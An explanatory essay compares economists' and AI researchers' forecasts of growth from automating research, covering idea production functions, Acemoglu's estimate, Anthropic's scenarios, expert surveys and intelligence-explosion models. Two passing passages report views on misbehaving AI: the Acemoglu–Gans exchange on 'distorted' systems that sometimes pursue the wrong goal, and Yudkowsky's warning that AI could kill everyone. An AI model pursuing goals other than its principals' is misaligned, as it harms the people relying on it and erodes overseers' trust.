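# Why economists and AI researchers disagree about growth from automating research

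## What do the two camps predict, and what ideas are needed to compare them?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate of around 2 percent a year for about 150 years. Many AI researchers expect growth to speed up sharply once AI systems can do research, especially AI research, because a machine that improves technology can also help build better machines. They speak of growth of 10 to 30 percent a year, sometimes more. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add a few percentage points at most over the coming decade, and often only a fraction of a point.

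### How far apart the forecasts are

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, most of them for roughly the decade to 2035. They run from 0.07 percentage points to 30, a factor of more than 400. Twelve of the fourteen sit at 2.8 points or lower, the other two at 18 and 30, and there is nothing in between. Four of the low ones:

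- Daron Acemoglu of MIT (April 2024) put the gain in US total factor productivity, a measure of efficiency, at no more than 0.71 percent in total over ten years.
- Economists at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries (December 2024), expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to the same measure.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania (September 2025), projected US GDP 1.5 percent higher in 2035 than it would be without AI.
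- Goldman Sachs (March 2023) expected just under 1.5 points a year of extra US labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, in the ten years after businesses widely adopt AI.

On the high side, two forecasts come from Cunningham's list and two from people in the AI industry:

- The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (March 2024) simulated an advanced economy in which AI can do all work within 20 years. Output there grows by about 18 percent a year.
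- Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI (March 2025), built a model called GATE in which gross world product, the GDP of all countries together, grows by 30 percent a year by 2035.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 of growth rates of "30%/year and beyond", which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes to mean by the end of the decade.
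- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (February 2026), said AI could push GDP growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Some are for efficiency and others for total output, and some cover the US while others cover the world. Cunningham's column is for growth above the usual rate, but the 18 and the 30 in it are total rates, so both should be two or three points lower. That correction is small compared with the gap between the predictions. It matters more that several of the high figures are conditional. Korinek and Suh calculated what would follow if AI could do all work, but did not forecast that it will.

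News coverage tends to present conditional projections as forecasts. In October 2026, The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a "forecast" from Anthropic, cited by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, who conceded that it sounded outlandish. The $44 trillion figure matches the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). Across the three, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The economists do not assign a probability to any of the scenarios.

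Some estimates are also dated, mostly the low ones, several of which rest on what AI could do in 2023 or 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI had advanced faster than nearly everyone except company leaders had expected. Those forecasts were about AI's abilities, though, and faster progress there need not mean faster economic growth.

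Over longer horizons the camps are, if anything, further apart. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, compared their forecasts at a Stanford seminar in October 2025, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. Leading growth economists in one survey expected growth of about 2 percent a year for the coming century, and most were 90 percent confident that it would be between 1 and 4 percent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 40 percent chance that a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, will exist by 2040.

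### What the growth rates mean

Annual growth percentages make it hard to see how much is at stake, because growth compounds. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. The table shows how much richer people would be after 15 years at four different rates.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years | Time to double |
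|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times | 35 years |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 years |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 years |

The US economy now produces a little over $30 trillion a year. After fifteen years, that would rise to about $40 trillion at 2 percent annual growth and more than $1,500 trillion at 30 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly $1,000 trillion by 2035, though partly by applying a growth rate meant for the whole world to the US alone. Even growth of 4 or 5 percent, though low compared with the highest forecasts, would be very unusual for a rich country.

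### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It includes a loaf of bread sold to a household but doesn't count the flour in it separately. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices.

A bakery can turn out more bread by hiring another baker or buying another oven. It can also reorganise its mornings so that the same bakers and ovens produce more loaves. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures that last sort of gain across a whole economy. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

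TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

In the US about 60 cents of each dollar of output go to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 0.5 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that growth and labour for 0.3, which leaves 1 point for TFP.

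A rise in TFP usually lifts output by more than its own size, because firms also invest more when they become more efficient. That is why the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. The difference in measures explains only a little of the gap between Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's estimates.

### Ideas and the people who find them

Over the long run, most TFP growth comes from new ideas. The whole dispute depends on the fact that ideas, unlike other inputs, are what economists call non-rival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. An oven bakes one batch at a time, but every kitchen in the world can use the same recipe. With the same recipe, twice as many bakers and ovens make twice as much bread. If the extra people also come up with a better recipe, output more than doubles.

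An idea production function is an equation that gives the speed of technical progress from the research effort and the technology that already exists. A common version is:

growth rate of technology = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. Picking mushrooms in a wood illustrates the other two symbols, λ and β. Twice as many pickers find more mushrooms, but perhaps not twice as many, because they search some of the same spots; λ measures this effect and is usually one or less. The pickers also clear the easy places first, so each further basket takes longer to fill, and β measures how quickly the search gets harder.

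For technology to grow at a steady rate, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by (λ/β) × n percent a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is roughly how many times technology doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, research effort that grows by 1 percent a year produces 1 percent technical progress a year. If the effort stops growing, progress slows towards zero. This model, called semi-endogenous growth, is the standard one among growth economists. In it, a one-off jump in the number of researchers makes the economy permanently richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

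That ties growth to population. A country can move a larger share of its people into research for some decades, but the share cannot exceed one, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. For most of history, growth sped up because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the end of that acceleration by the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer produced extra researchers.

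Machines that do research could restore the loop, with chips taking the place of children. Extra output would pay for more chips, the chips would run more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output. Besiroglu gives the example of a data-centre chip that costs about $50,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, which is far from certain, the chip could earn back its price within about a year. The stock of chips could then double faster than any human population ever has. Whether the loop would speed up depends on whether the AI workforce grows quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

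### Tasks, substitutes and complements

Most of the economists' models treat the economy as a large collection of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI might chart patients' vital signs and order supplies by itself, and help write discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. The nurse's job changes but doesn't disappear, and how much AI adds to output depends on which tasks it takes over and how widely hospitals use it.

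The effect of automation on growth also depends on how the tasks fit together. Tea and coffee are substitutes, because people can drink more tea when coffee becomes expensive. Left and right shoes are complements, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. The task elasticity measures where a pair of tasks lies between these cases. At an elasticity of 0.5, a task that becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another gains only about 5 percent in relative quantity. Its share of total spending therefore shrinks, and spending shifts to tasks that have not become cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly are weak links that limit total output.

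Korinek and colleagues set the task elasticity at 0.5, though they note that published estimates fall both above and below one. AI research raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because it needs both labour, from people or AI systems, and computing power for experiments. The compute-labour elasticity measures how easily more research labour can make up for less computing power. Papers often write both elasticities as σ, but they measure different things, and evidence about one is of little use in estimating the other.

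### Explosive growth and hyperbolic growth

Both camps use "explosion" loosely for two different claims. Explosive growth means growth at least ten times as fast as the average of the past century, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent for the world economy. Hyperbolic growth means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equations reach infinity at a finite date, called the "singularity". No real economy can do that, so the model must stop being accurate by that date.

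An economy can have either explosive growth or a singularity without the other. If it grew at a constant 30 percent a year, its growth would be explosive, but it would never reach a singularity. Suppose instead that an economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Its first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Yet its growth rate is only 2.5 percent after ten years and 4 percent after 25, and doesn't reach 20 percent until year 45.

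Neither an ordinary decade nor a fast one would therefore settle whether the people who expect hyperbolic growth are right. For the same reason, someone can consistently forecast modest growth for next year and extremely fast growth for the next decade. Elon Musk, for example, endorsed a post in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reported that Musk's guess for US growth in 2027 was about 4 percent.

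### Who is in which camp

"Economists" and "AI researchers" are loose labels. The best direct comparison is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026. Both groups' median forecast for US growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.5 percent a year. For the late 2040s, the median was 2.5 percent among the economists and 3 percent among the AI experts. When Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians for the late 2040s rose to 3.5 percent among the economists and 5.3 percent among the AI experts. The AI experts were more optimistic, but their median was still far below 30 percent.

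The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and nearly half of the AI experts work on policy at think tanks and research institutes, not at companies that build AI. The medians also don't reflect the highest forecasts. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent if AI progress is rapid. The survey also included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. One of them, the blogger Bayesian Investor, forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050 in the same scenario.

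Several well-known figures fit neither label. Korinek, an economics professor who now leads research at Anthropic, told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that fully automating AI research might bring a growth explosion within as little as three years. But the 2030 scenarios Korinek wrote with the growth theorist Charles Jones leave out some of the feedback that could cause such an explosion, and in them AI's effect on research adds very little to growth. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's GATE model, does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the US over the next ten years. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI but still regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, mainly expects ordinary growth of about 5 percent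 a year until the day "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*).

### Where the forecasts part ways

Someone's profession is thus a poor guide to their forecast. Their answers to these questions are a better one:

- What will AI be able to do, and by when? A forecaster who assumes that AI touches a twentieth of all tasks cannot arrive at 18 percent growth, whatever the model.
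- How quickly do new ideas get harder to find? This decides whether automated research feeds on itself or fades.
- Can a great many AI researchers make up for a shortage of computing power, or do they end up waiting in line for chips?
- How much do the tasks that people still do hold back everything else?
- Does most of the extra growth come from automating research, or from automating the rest of the economy's work?
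- How long will regulation, construction, energy supply and slow adoption delay growth that the technology would otherwise allow?

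## Do the camps disagree about AI or about economics?

The two camps may forecast different growth because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, or because they disagree about how an economy responds to a very capable technology. Watching AI improve should settle most of the dispute if it is about AI, but camps that disagree about economics could agree on every detail of AI in 2035 and still forecast very different growth. One way to find out which it is is to compare forecasts that use the same economics but different assumptions about AI, and see how much they differ. Another is to ask people to assume the same AI capabilities and see whether their growth forecasts then agree.

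### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) contains the best-known low forecast. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small cost savings across an economy. If a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1 percent more productive. To estimate the productivity gain from AI, an economist therefore needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average cost saving there.

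The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, lay out Acemoglu's calculation as a product of four numbers:

1. Tasks that AI could speed up considerably make up 19.9 percent of GDP. This figure comes from a study that rated how much time large language models could save on each task.
2. Businesses will find AI worth its cost in 23 percent of those tasks, according to research on computer vision (software that interprets images). Together, the first two numbers mean that AI affects about 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years.
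3. Where businesses do use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27 percent. That is the average of a 14 percent gain among customer-service agents and a 40 percent gain among analysts.
4. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the affected work, so the total cost of that work falls by about 15 percent.

TFP gain over ten years = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

That is 0.07 percentage points a year. Many commentators still use the limit of 0.71 percent from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The published version lowered it to 0.66 percent.

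Acemoglu argues that even this may be too high, because the early experiments measured tasks that AI learns easily. Later gains, he says, will have to come from harder tasks, such as hiring the right candidate, where success depends on context and is hard to measure. According to AI Frontiers, he and Korinek differ mainly over this distinction between easy and hard tasks. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI climbs as it gets more computing power and data.

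The formula leaves out the effect that additional discoveries from automated research would have on growth. It values a scientist's hour at its cost, like any other hour of work. Research spending in the US is about 3.5 percent of GDP, so if AI made all of that research free, the formula would give a one-time gain of about 3.5 percent.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the formula and got a result about ten times as high.

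| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that work where AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The largest difference is in the first row. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a study of the abilities jobs require, while Acemoglu used a study of individual tasks. For the second row, they objected that 23 percent is the share at today's prices, and computing has been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year. At that pace, AI would pay for itself in about half of the tasks after ten years. For the third, they added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, and used a higher figure for customer service because the agents there kept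 improving after the first month.

So these economists' estimates differ tenfold even though they agree about the economics. Their inputs are also very uncertain. When Aghion and Bunel ran the formula with the lowest and then the highest published value for each input, their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they calculated that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it repeated Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it repeated the American computer boom around 2000. Those figures are close to their central estimate of 0.68, but the comparison assumes that AI is the same kind of technology. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI's effect on the production of ideas, which they expect to raise growth permanently by an amount they consider hard to estimate.

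This formula cannot produce explosive growth with any choice of inputs. If AI could help with every task, every use paid for itself and labour costs disappeared, the formula would give growth of 57 percent over ten years, or about 4.6 percent a year. Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, so the result is not a forecast. But an economist who starts from this formula has made a decision about economics that rules out growth of 30 percent a year before choosing any inputs.

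Acemoglu still has doubts about AI itself. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions online, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects them with replies. Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", systems that become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Joshua Gans, also an economist, answered that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. Gans's point seems right for growth, because a system that sometimes pursues the wrong goal can still do an enormous amount of work, although businesses may be slower to trust it. Acemoglu's remedy, according to Gans, is to confine AI to safe domains, and that would limit growth however capable AI became.

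### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use a single economic model for scenarios that cover a much wider range of assumptions about AI. The table shows the main inputs for 2030 and the result.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work that people actually give to AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
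| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The model is similar to Acemoglu's but more elaborate. In the modest scenario, its simplest version multiplies labour's share of income (0.6) by the share of work done with AI (0.04) and the saving (0.30 on the model's logarithmic scale). This gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent, the same as Acemoglu's, but the economy reaches it by 2030. GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses also invest more.

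In the extreme scenario GDP gains twenty times as much as in the modest one, and growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues did not change the task elasticity or the supply of capital between scenarios. Besides the inputs in the table, they varied how much of its work AI does without a person, from half in the modest scenario to nine-tenths in the extreme one. They also varied how many new tasks appear for people, from one for every two that AI automates to none, and assumed that displaced workers find it harder to change occupation in the extreme scenario. All three assumptions affect GDP. Different assumptions about AI, how people use it and what new work it creates are therefore enough to turn a forecast like Acemoglu's into one close to explosive growth.

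The public's beliefs about AI vary just as widely. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it, then ran the model on their answers. The typical answers gave a result close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

This is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. The second row of the table, on adoption, alone differs by a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios. Whether a hospital uses a capable AI depends on liability, training and budgets at least as much as on the AI, so that row is partly economics. The model also cannot show whether AI research would speed itself up. Korinek and colleagues included any such gains in the assumed cost savings, and the extra research that the model does calculate raises the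 stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Peter McCrory as saying that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

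### What experts expect from the same AI

Karger and colleagues ran the opposite test by holding AI progress fixed. Their survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish in months or even days what now takes years. AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI matches people's current cost and reliability. The scenario describes only abilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt them.

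Economists and AI experts barely differed in their forecasts of AI progress. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, and the AI experts gave it 62 percent. The economists gave the rapid scenario alone 14 percent.

When the two groups assumed the same AI, the gap between their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s widened from half a percentage point to 1.8 points. The economists' median was 3.5 percent a year, which is strikingly low given the machines they had been asked to imagine. The most recent decade in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992 to 2001. The economists were unsure of their forecasts, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, but even 7 percent is far below explosive growth.

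The economists' written explanations were mostly about the economy. The most common was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did, and take decades to raise productivity measurably. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars, or the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the researchers' summary, some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these constraints.

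Karger and colleagues also found that over 80 percent of the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2030 came from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring made up 16 percent, and disagreement about how far AI would progress made up 0.3 percent. They present this as evidence against Cunningham, who had concluded from published forecasts that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics".

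The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they describe different groups of people. The measurement covers disagreement among economists, and the middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7 and 20 percent. Their views on AI were so close that differences in those views could hardly have explained much of the disagreement. Cunningham's list ranges from Acemoglu, who has AI affecting 4.6 percent of tasks, to Korinek and Suh, who have it doing all of them. Differences that large easily outweigh differences in economics.

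The survey has other limits as a test. The rapid scenario has no upper bound, so some respondents may have pictured AI that just meets the description while others pictured AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken their case, but they found little sign of it in the written answers. They also suspect that the survey's prominent charts of past growth may have moved forecasts closer to historical rates. Finally, in the rapid scenario, economists and AI experts had the same median forecast of 2.5 percent annual TFP growth in the late 2040s, so it is unclear where the extra GDP growth that AI experts forecast would come from.

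Even so, the conditional forecasts are the most direct evidence available, and one check supports them. In February 2026 a separate group of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. If beliefs about AI were driving beliefs about growth, this group's growth forecasts should have been higher too.

### Argument has not closed the gap

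Perhaps the camps have not listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also organised the survey, tested this in 2022 with a tournament that the economist Matt Clancy describes in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026). It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts, who answered dozens of questions, including how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median initial estimate was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts.

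The participants then read one another's arguments. They could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

The Institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited 22 people with opposing views on AI, who spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

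Neither exercise compared economists with AI researchers. Superforecasters may not know any growth theory, though their median forecasts in the 2025–26 survey were close to the economists'. The tournament question also did not ask people to assume any particular level of AI, so a superforecaster could have answered 2.5 percent because they doubted that very capable AI will arrive or that it would make the economy grow so fast. The results show that the disagreement is persistent, but not what it is about.

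### Are the arguments too weak?

Clancy, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much. Their forecasts then mostly reflect the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. Clancy's main example is a 2026 growth model by Jones and Tonetti, which gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. Readers who already doubted the assumptions that lead to explosive growth have little reason to accept them after seeing the model.

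Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, makes the idea more exact. It uses odds. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if very fast growth is coming as it is if growth will stay normal. Both sides should then double their odds, which would take the sceptic from 5 percent to about 10 and the believer from 25 percent to 40. Raising the sceptic to 25 percent would take evidence more than six times as likely to appear if very fast growth is coming. No growth model is nearly that strong as evidence, because economists can build one for either outcome.

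Weak arguments can explain why the AI experts kept their estimate, but they don't explain so well why the superforecasters halved theirs, widening the gap between the two groups. People who read the same arguments in the same way should move in the same direction. So the two groups must have judged the arguments differently, or the superforecasters moved for some other reason, perhaps to fall in line with one another.

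The survey fits Clancy's account better. Many of the economists justified their forecasts with past growth rates, as people do when they have little other evidence. The large uncertainty within each forecast also suggests they did not think the evidence was strong.

In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to discuss AI that can do most or all of the work people do, from running companies to designing experiments. Besiroglu put the chance that such AI would bring explosive growth lasting at least a decade at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Since they were assuming much the same AI, most of that gap must have another source, and part of it was the history each relied on. Clancy pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2 percent a year. Besiroglu looked further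 back, to the farming and industrial revolutions, after which growth became much faster than before. Both describe the past fairly, and the historical record doesn't settle which pattern AI will follow.

Other parts of their disagreement are open to evidence. Both accepted that explosive growth probably requires AI to take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or to take over all of them. Besiroglu expected the world's computing power to go from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades. Clancy thought AI might take over tasks slowly and steadily, as machines did throughout the last century. How fast AI takes over tasks is a question about AI as much as about economics, and researchers can measure it as it happens.

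Besiroglu and Clancy also reasoned from different models of innovation. Besiroglu used the semi-endogenous model, in which AI workers restore an old loop where more output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas, which raised output again. Clancy used a model in which every invention requires a long series of tasks, and the slowest sets the pace. Growth also feeds on itself in Clancy's model once machines can do every task.

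## When does automating research make growth explode in a model?

Growth can cause further growth in both Besiroglu's and Clancy's models, but such a feedback loop can speed up, hold steady or slow down. The outcome depends on a few parameters, and economists have worked out the conditions for several kinds of economy.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

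"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. Even complete automation of AI research need not make progress accelerate. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or the research may have to wait for something the machines cannot supply, such as chips or data.

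### Software that improves itself

The simplest case is a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. In the idea production function, θ × S^λ × A^(−β), A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S therefore equals C × A, where C is the fixed amount of computing power, and the equation becomes:

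growth rate of software = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies useful research effort by 2^λ and makes further progress 2^β times as hard. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Growth is therefore hyperbolic only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one.

Suppose λ is 1, meaning that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. If r is 1.25, then β is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ... adds up to 7.7, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

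| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings (about 1,000 times as efficient) | 25 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a million times) | 164 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 7.7 years |

Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one, so they leave all three columns open.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that the outcome in the last row could happen even with a high r. Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, but it passes one at the same point. In a smooth equation, every improvement immediately contributes to the next, whereas people or machines have to design and train a real AI system before it can help with the next one. Suppose the gain in each cycle equals the square of the current level, starting from 1. The smooth equation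 reaches infinity after a single cycle. If the gains arrive only when a cycle ends, the level goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but never becomes infinite.

A singularity would require the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off. Economic growth could still be explosive during that period, but smooth models probably put it too early.

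### Automating goods and automating ideas

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) found that the effect of automation on economy-wide growth depends on which work machines take over. If machines do all the work of producing goods, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. If they do all the work of producing ideas, output can reach infinity at a finite date.

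Take goods first. Today, extra machines add less and less to output because there are only so many people to work with them. Once machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the growth rate becomes:

growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest, A is what a machine produces in a year relative to its cost, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, people invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces 30 percent of its cost each year, the economy grows by 3.5 percent a year. After about 70 years, better technology has doubled the machine's output to 60 percent of its cost, and the economy grows by 11 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review other models of this kind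 in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

When machines do all the research instead, the old loop between output and ideas returns, because more output buys more machines, which produce more ideas and so raise output. Aghion and colleagues showed that this loop ends in a singularity if β is below one. When λ is 1, this is again the condition that r exceeds one, although the feedback now comes from buying machines instead of improving software.

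They also found that a singularity does not always require complete automation. If the task elasticity is exactly one, the condition is:

e / (1 − a) × b / β > 1

Suppose machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share b of the tasks in research. Let e be the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 percent, and let β be the percentage by which the growth rate of technology falls, for the same research effort, when technology improves by 1 percent. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by e/(1 − a) percent, and a 1 percent increase in machines eventually raises technology by b/β percent. If the product of these two fractions is above one, each improvement in technology leads to a larger one, and the model produces a singularity. When machines do half the tasks in both production and research and β is 0.5, this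 happens if e is above 0.5.

Philip Trammell noticed and corrected an error in the 2019 chapter's proof of this result, though the condition was right. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found in December 2025.

With a task elasticity below one, automating a fixed share of research makes the economy richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate if ideas get harder to find. Human researchers remain essential, and growth still depends on how many there are. Growth rises permanently if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, because the same people can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity above one, accumulating machines would make growth explode without any further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as a reason to treat an elasticity below one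 as the natural assumption.

They also describe obstacles that could remain after complete automation. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". An intelligence explosion in purely mental work might add little to output if physical tasks are essential and AI cannot greatly improve them. Innovation could also slow down if AI replaced each invention with a better one almost immediately, because companies would then earn very little from any part of research that still needed paid people.

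### When AI can do only part of the research

The software-only model treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Ord notes that the model produces an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

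Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI gets done per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. When the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, growth explodes only if both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit research, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

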